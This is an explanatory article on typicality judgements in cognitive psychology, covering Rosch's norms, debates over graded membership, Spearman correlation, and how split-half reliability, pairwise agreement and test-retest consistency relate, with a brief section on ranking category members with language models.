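# Typicality judgements in people and in language models: ranking category members, measuring agreement, and timing retrieval

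## What a typicality judgement is

A typicality judgement is a judgement of how good an example something is of its category. Typicality is also called goodness of example or prototypicality. Psychologists collect these judgements by naming a category and asking people to rate or rank some of its members. For example, when the category is bird and the members are robin, sparrow, eagle, ostrich and penguin, most English speakers put the robin or the sparrow near the top and the ostrich or the penguin near the bottom.

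The American psychologist Eleanor Rosch, whose experiments in the 1970s made typicality judgements a standard tool, introduced the task to students using colour. In *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (1975), she asked them to imagine a true red, then an orangish red and a purple red, and pointed out that some reds are redder than others. In the same way, a retriever is a "doggy dog" and a Pekinese is less of one. A person may prefer to own the Pekinese and still judge the retriever the better example, because typicality does not depend on liking.

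### Typicality and membership

Typicality differs from category membership, which is whether a thing belongs to the category at all. Few people who rank the penguin last among birds mean that it is only partly a bird. English speakers can mark this difference in ordinary phrases. Rosch (1978), in *Principles of Categorization*, observed that "technically a bird" correctly describes a penguin but not a robin, because a robin is more than technically a bird.

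The psychologist James Hampton uses symbols to distinguish membership from typicality in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness* (2007). M is the degree to which a thing is a member of a category, from 0 (clearly not) to 1 (clearly so), and T is its typicality. Robins and penguins are both clearly birds, so M(robin) = M(penguin) = 1, but robins are more typical, so T(robin) > T(penguin). M falls between 0 and 1 only where membership is in doubt. For example, *Varieties of Natural Concepts* (Hampton, 2024) reports that 54 per cent of respondents agreed that an elevator is a vehicle.

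The psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith concluded from cases like the robin and the penguin that judgements of membership and typicality come from different mental processes. Hampton replies that this does not follow. A teacher can give both a pass and a graded mark for the same work, and two students who both pass can have very different marks. On Hampton's threshold model, people judge both membership and typicality by how similar a thing is to their idea of the category. Membership stays at 0 while the similarity is low, climbs through a borderline region, and then stays at 1, while typicality keeps rising. Robins and penguins are both similar enough to the idea of a bird to count as birds, but robins are more similar. Hampton tested the model on 482 items in 17 categories, for which McCloskey and Glucksberg had independently collected typicality ratings and yes-or-no membership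 decisions. The S-shaped curve that the model predicts was a very good first approximation to the data.

There are exceptions, mostly among natural kinds. Hampton found that people rate a whale higher for typicality as a fish than for membership in the category, and a seahorse higher for membership than for typicality. People seem to rely on biology when they decide whether something is a fish, and on resemblance when they decide whether it is a typical one. Experimenters who want to measure typicality therefore have to ask about it specifically, and the wording of the scale matters. Rosch's 1975 scale ran from 1 for a very good example to 7 for a very poor one, but the instructions also allowed a 7 for anything that was "not a member at all", so a 7 for a doubtful item could mean either.

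### The classical view

The ranking of birds matters mainly because it fits poorly with a much older idea of what a category is. Smith and Medin (1981), in *The Classical View*, trace that idea back to Aristotle. On the classical view, a set of features defines each category. Each feature is necessary, meaning that every member has it, and together the features are sufficient, meaning that anything with all of them is a member. For example, a figure is a square if and only if it is closed and has four sides of equal length and equal angles. The features also have to be essential, not just common to all members. Being unmarried is part of what makes a man a bachelor, but not wearing a wedding band isn't, even if no bachelor happens to wear one.

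If a definition were all there is to a category, the five birds should be equally typical, because each has all the defining features of a bird. In the tradition Rosch described, categories have clear boundaries, and everything inside them is a full and equal member.

Before researchers asked people to rank category members by typicality, the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein had already questioned whether everyday concepts can be defined. He argued in 1953 that nobody can say what all games have in common. Solitaire has no teams, and ring-around-a-rosy has no winner. Amusement doesn't define games either, since professional footballers may not find their matches amusing, and whistling can amuse without being a game. Smith and Medin take the argument seriously but point out that it is empirical. Decades of analysis have failed to find defining features for many everyday concepts, which counts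 against the classical view that concepts have such features but doesn't prove that the features don't exist.

The rankings do not prove it either, because a category can have a strict definition and still have better and worse examples. Lupyan (2026), in *Categorization*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives triangles as an example. People rate a triangle with three unequal sides as less typical than an equilateral one, and they are much more likely to deny that it is a "real" triangle, or to insist that its angles do not add up to 180 degrees. Hampton notes that birds do have several defining features. In 1974, Smith, Shoben and Rips proposed one way to reconcile definitions with typicality, in which defining features determine membership and merely characteristic features, such as flying or singing, determine typicality.

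This defence of the classical theory works, but it adds something to the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) therefore seems about right in saying that the classical theory is consistent with the findings on typicality but doesn't explain them.

### From colours to everyday nouns

Rosch proposed instead that a category has an internal structure, with its members ordered from the clearest cases to poorer ones, whether or not the category has a sharp boundary. The idea came from colour categories. People can readily pick out a good red, though hardly anyone can define red by a list of features.

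Rosch, who published some of the early work under the name Heider, studied the Dani of New Guinea, who had no concepts of hue like those of English speakers. In one experiment, Rosch taught colour and shape categories to 162 people. Some categories had a striking colour or form at their centre, and in others the striking item was off-centre. People learned the categories with a striking centre more easily. Even when the striking item was off-centre, they tended to learn it faster and to choose it more often as the most typical example. In a later experiment, people judged whether two colour patches were the same. Being told the name of the colour beforehand made them faster to judge identical patches the same when the patches were good examples of that colour, and slower when they were poor examples.

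Rosch and Mervis (1975) called colour the domain with the least equivocal evidence for this kind of structure. Colour is also a special case, because the physiology of vision may determine which colours are the best examples, as Rosch allowed, and physiology is unlikely to determine the best example of furniture. Rosch therefore also studied nouns, and in 1975 she collected ratings for members of ten superordinate categories, which are broad categories such as furniture or bird whose members have everyday names of their own.

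Roberson, Davies and Davidoff (2000), in *Color categories are not universal*, tried to replicate Rosch's work on colour with speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea with five basic colour terms, and did not find the privileged status she had reported for certain colours. Their dispute with Rosch is about whether the same colours are privileged for everyone. Whether speakers of one language rank birds or furniture in the same order is a narrower question, and we can answer it without knowing who is right about the Dani.

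### Prototypes and exemplars

Rosch argued that, for most natural categories, the word "prototype" refers to people's judgements of how typical each member is. She called the prototype "a convenient grammatical fiction" and warned against thinking of it as a picture in the mind, such as one of the ideal bird. Psychologists have given two main answers to the further question of what people keep in memory that leads them to make these judgements.

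According to prototype theories, people store a summary of the category, such as the properties that birds usually have, and compare each new thing with it. According to exemplar theories, they store the particular birds they have met and compare the new thing with those. The robin is more typical than the penguin on both accounts. It has most of the properties in the summary (it is small, it flies, it sings) and resembles many of the birds that a person is likely to remember, while the penguin is a poor match on both comparisons. Hampton therefore says that the threshold model can use either kind of similarity.

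Experiments with artificial categories come closer to showing whether people store an average of the members they have seen or the particular members. In 1968 Posner and Keele drew patterns of dots, made distorted copies by moving each dot at random, and trained people to sort the copies into categories. They then classified the original patterns, which they had never seen, better than new distortions, as though they had averaged the copies. But Lupyan reports that people tend to recognise and classify items they have already seen more accurately than the unseen prototype, which suggests that they remember particular instances as well. A ranking of five birds is evidence that people have an order, but it cannot decide between theories of what they store, because more than one theory yields that order.

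### Comparing two orders

To say how far two people agree one needs a number, and the usual one for rankings is the Spearman correlation. It runs from −1, when one order is the exact reverse of the other, to 1, when the two are identical; values near 0 mean that knowing one order is of little help in guessing the other. For each item, take the difference d between its two ranks and square it. Add up the squares and put the sum into the formula, where n is the number of items:

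ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose one person ranks the birds in the order robin, sparrow, eagle, ostrich, penguin, and a second ranks them sparrow, robin, eagle, penguin, ostrich.

| Bird | First person's rank | Second person's rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Sparrow | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Eagle | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Ostrich | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| Penguin | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

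The squares sum to 4. With five items the denominator is 5 × 24 = 120, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. If the second person had reversed the whole order, the squares would have summed to 40 and the correlation would have been 1 − 240/120 = −1.

A correlation of 0.8 is weak evidence of agreement when the list has only five items. Five items have 120 possible orders, and eight of these match the first person's order at least this closely, so someone who shuffled the names at random would score 0.8 or better about one time in fifteen. With fifty items, a score that high would be almost impossible to reach by chance. The measure also uses only the order of the items, so it would not show that a person thinks the robin and the sparrow almost equally good examples and the penguin far worse than either. When items tie, the usual practice is to give each the average of the places they share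 and compute an ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks, because the short formula is exact only without ties.

### Rankings from a language model

The same arithmetic applies when a computer produces one of the two orders. A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large amount of text, to assign a probability to each word (or piece of a word) that might come next in a passage. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. Such products quickly become tiny, so researchers use the logarithm of the probability (the log-probability), which turns the product into a sum. If a model assigned "robin" a probability of 0.01 at some point in a sentence and "penguin" 0.001, their natural log-probabilities would be about −4.6 and −6.9. The more likely word has the log-probability nearer to zero, so researchers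 can rank a list of birds by their log-probabilities.

The model represents each word internally as an embedding, a list of often hundreds or thousands of numbers. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings, so a researcher can also rank birds by how close their embeddings are to the embedding of "bird". Many current models can answer questions, so a researcher can also give a model the instructions a student would get and record the ratings it writes. These methods may give different orders. Lupyan notes that large language models reproduce human-like typicality ratings although they learn almost entirely from language, without having seen a robin or a penguin.

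Researchers use the task to answer three questions. The first is whether people agree about the order. Rosch held that without such agreement there would be no point in discussing the matter further. The second is whether the order predicts speed, so that people confirm "a robin is a bird" sooner than "a penguin is a bird". If it does, typicality is more than an opinion that people make up when asked. The third is whether a language model produces the same order as people do, which can be tested only to the extent that people agree on an order.

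## Collecting typicality rankings from people

To collect a typicality ranking of birds, a researcher has to decide which birds to include, whom to ask and how to word the question. Rosch made these decisions for ten categories in 1975, in the first of a series of nine experiments, and later researchers copied much of her procedure. She made several of her choices because she needed the ratings for the experiments that followed, in which people would see good, middling and poor examples of a category, sometimes as words and sometimes as pictures.

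### Choosing the categories and the items

In 1973 Rosch collected ratings of only six items in each of eight categories. She picked the six in advance to range from good examples to poor ones, and some of the categories were abstract. For the 1975 study she wanted a systematic sample, so she began with all the concrete nouns that occur at least ten times in Kučera and Francis's 1967 sample of written English. A category counted as common if at least five of its members were on this list. It counted as concrete if a picture could unmistakably represent each member, which excluded categories such as relative and number.

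Only 17 categories passed, and Rosch dropped seven of them for one of three reasons. Some of the seven consisted of parts, such as parts of the body. A hand is part of a body, but it isn't a kind of body the way a robin is a kind of bird. Some had ambiguous names. People often say "animal" when they mean "mammal", so a low rating for a lizard might reflect only how the rater understood the word. Others, such as food, overlapped with too many other categories. The remaining ten were fruit, bird, vehicle, vegetable, sport, tool, toy, furniture, weapon and clothing.

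The items came from Battig and Montague's 1969 tables, which show how many people named each item when asked to list members of a category. Rosch took every item that at least ten people had named, then added rarer answers at random until each category had 50 to 60 items. She left out jokes and answers from people who had obviously misheard the category name. Because she used other people's lists, she could not favour examples that suited her hypothesis. The lists do contain some odd entries, such as Africa as a country. Uyeda and Mandler (1980) asked people to rate how good an example it was in *Prototypicality norms for 28 semantic categories*, because they used the first 30 items from each list.

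An item's rating might also depend on what else is on the page. Rosch reused six of the 1973 categories in 1975, so she could compare how people ordered the six original items in each category alone and among 50 or more others. The two orders were identical in all six categories. This was a fairly easy test because she had chosen original items that were far apart in typicality, so it gives little evidence about whether two close items would keep their order.

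### Asking the question

The raters were students in three psychology classes, who filled in the forms as class work. Rosch excluded those who were not native speakers of English or had not finished, which left 209. Each made between 500 and 600 judgements. Every category had its own page, and the page order varied randomly between students. On each page, 116 students saw the items in one random order and the rest saw them in another, so Rosch could check whether the order made a difference.

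After the examples of the true red and the "doggy dog", the instructions asked how well each item fitted the student's "idea or image" of the category, with a 4 for a moderate fit. The instructions also told students not to worry about why they felt as they did, or about whether other people felt the same way. This last point is important for measuring agreement, because if students had tried to guess the usual answer, some of the agreement would have come from the guessing.

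Uyeda and Mandler gave similar instructions to 100 students in San Diego, but also asked them to imagine teaching a child what a dog is and to consider whether they would point to a German shepherd or a Pekinese. This addition may make the task clearer, but it also changes it slightly, because a good teaching example has to be one the child will recognise.

Rosch and Mervis said a chair is a more reasonable example of furniture than a radio. Uyeda and Mandler, who covered all ten of Rosch's categories and 18 more, found the same difference. Some of their mean ratings follow, where 1 is best.

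| Category | Among the most typical | Among the least typical |
|---|---|---|
| Bird | dove 2.04, bluejay 2.14, robin 2.16, sparrow 2.16 | pheasant 4.62, vulture 4.74 |
| Fruit | orange 1.14, apple 1.18, pear 1.64 | avocado 5.28, tomato 5.28 |
| Furniture | chair 1.24, table 1.26, couch 1.32 | radio 5.30, picture 5.32 |
| Vehicle | car 1.12, auto 1.22, truck 1.78 | tank 4.96, skates 5.90 |
| Weapon | pistol 1.40, gun 1.40, rifle 1.44 | hammer 5.86, automobile 6.18 |

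### Ratings or rankings, words or pictures

Both studies collected ratings and then ranked the items by their mean rating. Putting 50 items in order is hard, and it forces people to separate items they think are equally typical. Ratings allow ties and preserve some of the information a ranking loses about how far apart items are in typicality.

A ranking can make small differences look important. The dove ranks first among the birds and the robin third, but their mean ratings differ by only 0.12. Fifty people rated each bird, and the standard deviation for both was about 1.3 or 1.4, so each mean has a standard error of about 0.2 (the standard deviation divided by the square root of 50). A different group of students could easily have put the robin first. Uyeda and Mandler found that the rank orders from two halves of their raters agreed less closely than the mean ratings did, because, they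 explained, a small difference in ratings often becomes a larger one in ranks.

People who rate a word may respond partly to the word itself, so the choice between words and pictures matters. In Uyeda and Mandler's list, "sofa" scored 1.48 and "davenport" 3.26, although "davenport" is an American name for a kind of sofa. Some students may have had a particular, less typical sofa in mind, and others may hardly have known the word. A picture would avoid the problem of unfamiliar words, but it has to show one particular sofa, while a word lets the rater think of any. Uyeda and Mandler report that Rosch and Mervis also found reliable ratings with pictures, so the agreement among raters does not depend on using words.

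### Poor examples and non-members

A 7 on Rosch's scale could mean either a very poor example or a non-member, so an item's average may mix judgements of typicality with judgements of membership. If half the raters think an item is an excellent example and give it a 1, while the other half think it isn't a member and give it a 7, the mean is 4, the same as if everyone had rated it a moderately good example.

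Something like this may have happened with the tomato. Its mean rating as a vegetable in Uyeda and Mandler was 3.28, with a standard deviation of 2.30, the largest for any vegetable on the list. Ratings that vary this much on a seven-point scale must include many near the ends. Some of the students probably thought of salads, and others remembered that a tomato is botanically a fruit. We can't tell from the mean how many were in each group.

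Rosch recognized this problem. In her second experiment, hearing a category name in advance affected responses to good and poor examples differently. She ran the third to check whether this was only because people didn't think the poor examples were members, and concluded that it wasn't. This supports her use of the ratings in those experiments, but it doesn't show whether someone who rated an item 7 thought it was a poor example or not a member at all.

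McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, avoided the problem by asking different people the two questions. At Princeton University, 30 students decided whether each of 540 items belonged to a category, and another 24 students rated the items for typicality. The items covered 18 categories and included some that plainly did not belong, such as a cucumber as furniture. The first group repeated all their decisions a few weeks later.

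McCloskey and Glucksberg found that people agreed with each other, and with their own earlier answers, about whether highly typical items and unrelated items belonged to a category, such as chairs and cucumbers for furniture. People disagreed about items of intermediate typicality, such as bookends, and often changed their minds about them. In one category, only 2 or 3 per cent of answers differed from the majority for items with a mean typicality above 9 out of 10. For an item in the same category with a mean of 8.04, 53 per cent of the students' answers were that it was not a member. The researchers concluded that natural categories are fuzzy sets, with no clear boundary between members and non-members.

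The second session helps to separate two explanations for why people disagree. Suppose, to use Hampton's example, that 60 per cent of people say that chess is a sport. If everyone is unsure and says yes with a probability of 0.6 each time, one person's two answers would differ 48 per cent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and so would the answers of two different people. If instead 60 per cent firmly believe that chess is a sport and 40 per cent firmly believe that it isn't, two people would still disagree 48 per cent of the time, but nobody would change their mind between sessions. McCloskey and Glucksberg's students did change their minds, though less often than they disagreed with each other. As Hampton says, it is probably true both that people are unsure about borderline items and that they draw the line in different places.

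### How well typicality predicts membership

Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-Based Categorization and Fuzziness of Natural Categories*, reports the results of testing the threshold model on McCloskey and Glucksberg's data. The correlation between an item's mean typicality and the proportion of people who accepted it as a member was 0.89. Part of this correlation was expected, because clear non-members, such as a bee in the category of birds, score low on both measures. Hampton therefore also looked at the 324 items that between 5 and 95 per cent of people accepted, and found that the correlation between the predicted and actual proportions was still 0.85.

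Hampton had to adjust the typicality scores for each category to make the predictions. Items that half the people accepted as members had quite different typicality scores across categories, probably because the lists contained different proportions of members and non-members, and raters fitted the scale to each list. So a 6 for a bird and a 6 for a vehicle may not represent the same degree of typicality, even when the same people give both ratings.

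Typicality predicted membership much better in some categories than in others. The correlation was 0.98 for borderline birds but 0.68 for fish and animals. Acceptance rates for fish with typicality scores between 5 and 6 ranged from 20 to 90 per cent.

Hampton found 36 items that were well away from the predicted curve and suggested several reasons:

- People give low typicality ratings to things they don't know well, such as the sea anemone and the sampan, even when they accept them as members.
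- Some things look like members but are not, as with the whale among fish.
- An association can raise a rating without making something a member. Orange juice is closely connected with fruit, and fever with disease.
- Another category may fit better. People may have rejected the stove and the refrigerator as furniture because they thought of them as appliances.

Hampton then asked 20 students in Chicago to judge the items for properties such as familiarity and association. Their answers supported the first three explanations. Hampton also points out that asking how typical an item is presupposes that it belongs to the category. Someone asked how typical a refrigerator is as furniture may accept that it is furniture and rate it accordingly. A typicality rating is therefore a good but imperfect guide to membership.

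### Typical odd numbers

A more basic reason not to infer graded membership from graded ratings comes from *What some concepts might not be* (Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman, 1983), which repeated Rosch's 1973 experiments with eight categories. Four were of the kind earlier researchers had used (sport, vehicle, fruit and vegetable), and four have exact definitions (odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure).

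In the first experiment, people gave graded ratings for all eight categories. They rated some odd numbers as better examples than others, although every whole number is either odd or not. In the second, people judged whether sentences about the items were true, and they were faster for the more typical members of both kinds of category. In the third, Armstrong and colleagues asked a new group directly whether membership in each category is a matter of degree. This group judged that categories such as odd number are well defined, but then still gave their members graded typicality ratings.

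The argument from ratings to membership had gone roughly like this:

1. If people give graded typicality ratings for a category, membership in it is a matter of degree.
2. People give graded typicality ratings for fruit.
3. So membership in fruit is a matter of degree.

The results for odd number show that the first premise is false. Fruit may still lack a definition or a sharp boundary, but that conclusion needs other evidence. The speed of people's answers can't provide it, since speed also varied with typicality in the categories that have definitions.

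Armstrong and colleagues outlined a theory that could explain the findings, in which a concept has a core that determines what belongs to the category and a separate procedure that people use to identify members. For odd number, the core would be the definition, and the typicality ratings would come from the identification procedure. This resembles the proposal by Smith, Shoben and Rips to separate defining features from characteristic ones. Armstrong and colleagues were not satisfied with the theory as a general account, because they doubted that lists of features could describe most concepts.

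This objection is weaker against McCloskey and Glucksberg's evidence than against the ratings, because their evidence comes from decisions about membership. But those decisions can also be wrong, even when a category has a definition. In Lupyan's example, people sometimes deny that an untypical triangle is a "real" one. Disagreement about bookends is good evidence that people have no shared, precise rule that they apply reliably to furniture, but weaker evidence about what furniture is.

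### The reply from prototype theory

Hampton replies that concepts such as rectangle and prime number are outside the scope of prototype theory, because their properties follow from a stipulated definition or a proof, and people do not learn them by observing examples. Grandmother is similar. A woman is a grandmother if she is the mother of a parent, whether or not she has white hair and bakes cookies, though these traits would make her a more typical one. Hampton accepts that typicality and membership have different sources in such cases, and claims only that both depend on similarity to the prototype for most everyday concepts, which are much harder to define.

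This is a reasonable limit to place on the theory, but if people give graded ratings both for categories with prototypes and for categories with definitions, we cannot tell from the ratings which kind a category is. Prototype theorists have to rely on other evidence, such as the close relation between how typical a borderline bird is and whether people accept it as a bird.

The psychologist Lance Rips argued that similarity does not determine membership even in everyday categories. In one experiment, people read about a bird-like creature that came to look like an insect after contact with hazardous chemicals. They judged it more similar to an insect, and more typical of one, but more likely to be a bird. If typicality and membership depended on the same similarity, both judgements should have favoured the same category.

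Hampton accepts that this looks like a real exception but criticises the experiment. The same people answered all the questions together and may have felt they ought to vary their answers. The experimenters also asked how likely the creature was to be a bird, as though some of the facts were missing. In his own earlier study, Hampton told people about a fruit that grew on an orange tree but, because of special growing conditions, looked and tasted like a lemon. Only a third said it was really an orange, so people do not always put origin before appearance. Both experiments use very unusual cases, and we can learn little from them about how people classify an ordinary fruit or bird.

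### Published norms

Researchers who need typicality ratings often use norms, which are published tables of average responses. The three sets described here differ in size and in whether a higher number means more typical or less typical.

| Norms | Categories | Items in each | Raters | Most typical score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosch, 1975 | 10 | 50–60 | 209 | 1 out of 7 |
| McCloskey and Glucksberg, 1978 | 18 | 30 on average | 24 | 10 out of 10 |
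| Uyeda and Mandler, 1980 | 28 | 30 | 50 per category | 1 out of 7 |

A researcher who compares the first or third set with the second has to reverse one of the scales, or good agreement will appear as a strong negative correlation. McCloskey and Glucksberg also published the proportion of people who disagreed about each item's membership, so their set is the most useful of the three for studying borderline cases.

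Uyeda and Mandler had more categories than Rosch partly because they kept categories of parts, such as parts of a building. For the ten categories in both studies, the correlation between the mean ratings averaged 0.887. It was highest for weapons, at 0.952, and lowest for birds, at 0.713. One likely reason for the low correlation for birds is that Uyeda and Mandler's 30 birds were all fairly ordinary. The list had no penguin or ostrich, and the mean ratings ran only from 2.04 to 4.74, whereas those for weapons ran from 1.40 to 6.18. When ratings are close together, small differences between groups of raters change the order more easily.

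Norms also reflect where and when researchers collected them. The San Diego students rated California the best example of a state, at 1.34, with Texas second at 2.30. The furniture category included the hi-fi, the hassock and the davenport, which many students today would not recognise. Because students in one country are also a narrow sample, Yoon, Feinberg and colleagues (2004) compared category norms across age groups in the United States and mainland China, and put the materials for both languages in an online archive.

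## Measuring how far people agree

A table of norms is useful only if another group of people would have produced roughly the same table. Rosch tested this on the 209 students who rated the ten categories in 1975. She split them randomly into two halves, averaged each item's ratings within each half, and correlated the two lists of averages. This correlation, called the split-half reliability, was .97 or higher in every category.

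Rosch also compared the average ratings of the 131 students who had lived mostly on the west coast of the United States with those of the 78 who had lived mostly on the east coast, and found correlations of .92 or higher. In nine of the ten categories, 95 per cent of the students gave a 1, the best possible score, to the item with the best average.

The 95 per cent is slightly weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because it concerns only one item out of 50 or more in each category, and Rosch chose that item by its average rating. An item can average close to 1 only if nearly everyone gives it a 1. Schuster's (2022) doctoral thesis *Prototype frames*, which compares typicality ratings from many studies, lists Rosch's average for the orange as 1.07, which leaves almost no room for disagreement. The result is still informative, since the students might have had no agreed favourite, but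 it is little evidence of how far they agreed on the order of the other items.

### Agreement between two people

The American psychologist Lawrence Barsalou objected, in *The Instability of Graded Structure* (1987), that Rosch had measured the stability of averages, and that two individuals may agree much less than two averages do. *Some New Evidence for Concept Stability* (Scott, 2003), a reply to Barsalou, reports Barsalou's figures. He correlated the ratings of every pair of people in each of 20 groups and took the mean for each group. These means ranged from .30 to .60.

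Barsalou also had people rate the same items twice. Test-retest consistency, the correlation between one person's two sets of ratings, was about .92 after an hour, .87 after a day and .80 after a week or more, according to *Barsalou* (2012), a summary of the chapter on the blog Academic Logbook.

These correlations are easier to interpret as choices. Suppose two people each see the same two items, drawn at random from a list, and say which is the better example. If their ratings follow a normal distribution, a correlation of .3 means that they choose the same item about 60 per cent of the time, and a correlation of .6 means about 70 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. A person whose own ratings on two occasions correlate at .8 repeats their earlier choice about 80 per cent of the time. Two group averages that correlate at .97 put the two items in the same order 92 per cent of the time.

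### Why both sets of figures are true

Each student's ratings reflect some opinions that most people share and some that are personal. When we average the ratings of a hundred students, the personal opinions mostly cancel out and the shared ones remain. The averages from two such groups can therefore be nearly identical even if the ratings of any two students differ a good deal.

A short calculation shows how much cancels out. Rescale each student's ratings so that, across the items, they have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The covariance between two students is then the same as their correlation, r. Now add up the ratings of the n students in one half. The variance of this total is n + n(n − 1)r, because each of the n students contributes a variance of 1 and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs contributes a covariance of r. The covariance between the totals of the two halves is n²r, because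 each student in one half pairs with all n students in the other. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation:

split-half reliability = n²r / (n + n(n − 1)r) = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Rosch had about 104 students in each half. If their pairwise agreement was .3, the bottom of Barsalou's range, the formula gives a split-half reliability of 31.2/31.9, or .98. A split-half reliability of .97 requires a pairwise agreement of only about .24.

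| Pairwise agreement | 5 raters in each half | 15 in each half | 50 in each half | 104 in each half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .10 | .36 | .63 | .85 | .92 |
| .30 | .68 | .87 | .96 | .98 |
| .60 | .88 | .96 | .99 | .99 |

Rosch's students may therefore have agreed with each other no better than Barsalou's did. With halves this large, even a pairwise agreement of .1 would have produced a split-half reliability above .9.

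If west and east coast students had not differed at all, then with a pairwise agreement of .24 we would expect a correlation of about .97 between groups of 131 and 78. The lowest correlation Rosch found was about .92, so there was probably a small real difference between the coasts in at least one category.

We can check the formula against Scott's study, which gives both measures for the same raters. Thirty-one students in Ottawa rated 20 items in each of ten categories, so each half had 15 or 16 students. Six of the categories follow.

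| Category | Pairwise agreement | Split-half reliability from the formula | Split-half reliability observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | .70 | .97 | .97 |
| Animal | .52 | .94 | .94 |
| Toy | .43 | .92 | .94 |
| Monster | .22 | .81 | .78 |
| Furniture | .64 | .96 | .87 |
| Vegetable | .61 | .96 | .83 |

The formula's estimate is within .04 of the observed figure in seven of the ten categories, but too high for furniture, vegetable and fish. One likely reason is that a single random split of 31 people can put most of the unusual raters in the same half.

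### What the formula assumes

The formula holds when people rate independently, their ratings have about the same spread, and they are assigned to the two halves at random. It still holds when some pairs agree more than others, because r is the average over all pairs. A group can therefore contain two opposed camps and still have a high split-half reliability.

Suppose that 104 students think of sport mainly as physical effort and another 104 think of it mainly as skill. The correlation is .6 between two students in the same group and 0 between two students from different groups, so the average over all pairs is about .3. A random split puts roughly half of each group into each half of the sample, so the split-half reliability is still about .98. The average order would be very stable, but it would be a compromise that neither group holds.

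Something similar happens with real categories. *When Intensions Do not Map Onto Extensions* (Hampton and Passanisi, 2016) describes a study in which Verheyen and Storms could explain people's membership decisions better in five of eight categories by dividing the people into two or more groups. One group counted darts, chess and billiards as sports about 80 per cent of the time but hiking only 40 per cent, and another group did the reverse.

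Schuster looked for split opinions in typicality ratings from four studies that had kept every individual answer. Of 1,002 sets of ratings, each for one item in one category, 190 were widely spread and had more than one peak. Middling averages often reflected disagreement rather than a shared view that the item was a middling example. In one Dutch-language study, dates averaged 10.9 out of 20 as an example of a fruit, but only eight of the 28 raters gave them between 9 and 12, while five gave 17 or more and three gave 4 or less.

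Ratings also have to be independent, which is hard to guarantee in a classroom. Hampton and Passanisi found two students whose ratings correlated at .98 or above in five of six categories, while the typical correlation between two people in the group was about .4. They suspected that some students had copied, and excluded five of them.

### Which measure to use

Split-half reliability is the right measure for anyone who wants to use the average ratings. Rosch used hers to choose items for later experiments, so she needed to know that a new group of students would have sorted the items in much the same way, and her figures show that they would. But split-half reliability rises with the number of raters, so it can show that people agree more about one category than another only if the same number of people rated each.

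It is best to split the group at random many times and average the correlations. Schuster mentions a study that used 10,000 splits. The average correlation measures the reliability of mean ratings from half the group, and mean ratings from the whole group are more reliable. The same formula gives their reliability, which psychologists call Cronbach's alpha, when the total number of raters replaces n. For Rosch's ratings, a split-half reliability of .97 implies about .985 for all 209 students.

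Pairwise agreement is the right measure for claims about individuals, such as the claim that two speakers of English rank birds by typicality in the same order. It is the mean correlation over all pairs of raters. N raters form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so a group of 30 has 435. The expected value does not change with the size of the group, although a larger group gives a more precise estimate. The correlation between one person and the average of the others falls between pairwise agreement and split-half reliability.

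A researcher needs to measure test-retest consistency to find out whether a person ranks category members in a settled order. The second session should come long enough after the first that people cannot remember their answers. Memory probably raised Barsalou's figure of .92 after an hour somewhat.

### Why the choice of items matters

All of these measures depend on how widely the items range in typicality. Suppose one person ranks four birds in the order gull, crow, owl, heron, and another ranks them owl, gull, heron, crow. The squared differences between their ranks sum to 10, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − 60/60 = 0. If we add a robin, which both people rank first, and a penguin, which both rank last, they still disagree exactly as much about the original four birds. The squared differences still sum to 10, but with six items the correlation rises to 1 − 60/210, or .71.

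Let V be the variance of the items' shared typicality and E the variance of each person's departures from it. Pairwise agreement is then V/(V + E). If V and E are equal, agreement is .5. If we then choose items that range twice as widely in shared typicality, V quadruples and agreement rises to .8, even though people's departures are as large as before.

Hampton and Passanisi's results show the effect. In their first study, Sicilian students rated items that the researchers had chosen for their moderate typicality, because people are likely to disagree about such items. The twelve sciences were all fairly typical, with average ratings in published norms from 4.6 for archaeology to 6.6 for astronomy on a seven-point scale. Pairwise agreement was only .11 for sciences, compared with .53 for vegetables and an average of .37 over six categories.

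In a later study, Hampton and Passanisi included a highly typical item and a clear non-member in each category, and had students rank the items. Average pairwise agreement rose to .52. They attribute the increase to the added items, on which almost everyone agreed. Scott notes Barsalou's 1989 finding that people vary less when they rank items than when they rate them, so ranking may also have raised agreement.

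A low figure for pairwise agreement is hard to interpret without the list of items. Barsalou's range of .3 to .6 applies to his groups and his lists, and another researcher could get a higher or lower figure from the same people by asking them to rank different birds.

### Stable differences between people

As with the membership decisions in McCloskey and Glucksberg's study, testing the same people a second time helps to show whether they disagree because they hold different settled opinions. If they do, test-retest consistency should be higher than pairwise agreement.

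Hampton and Passanisi tested the same students twice, two weeks apart. In the first study, test-retest consistency was .62 and pairwise agreement was .37. In the ranking study, the figures were .73 and .52. Consistency was higher than agreement in every category in both studies.

Pairwise agreement reflects only the opinions that people share, while test-retest consistency also reflects each person's own lasting opinions. In the first study, then, about .37 of the variation in ratings was shared, .25 was personal but lasting (.62 − .37), and the remaining .38 changed between sessions. This is a rough estimate, which assumes that the three parts add together.

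Hampton and Passanisi also tested whether pairs of students who gave similar ratings in the first session did so again in the second. They measured the similarity of each pair's ratings in each session and correlated the two sets of similarities. The correlation was .28 when the ratings were for the same category in both sessions, but only .04 when they were for different categories, such as fish in one and sports in the other. In the ranking study, the correlations were .44 and .10. So students who resembled each other did so mainly because they shared views about particular categories, not because they used the rating scale in the same way.

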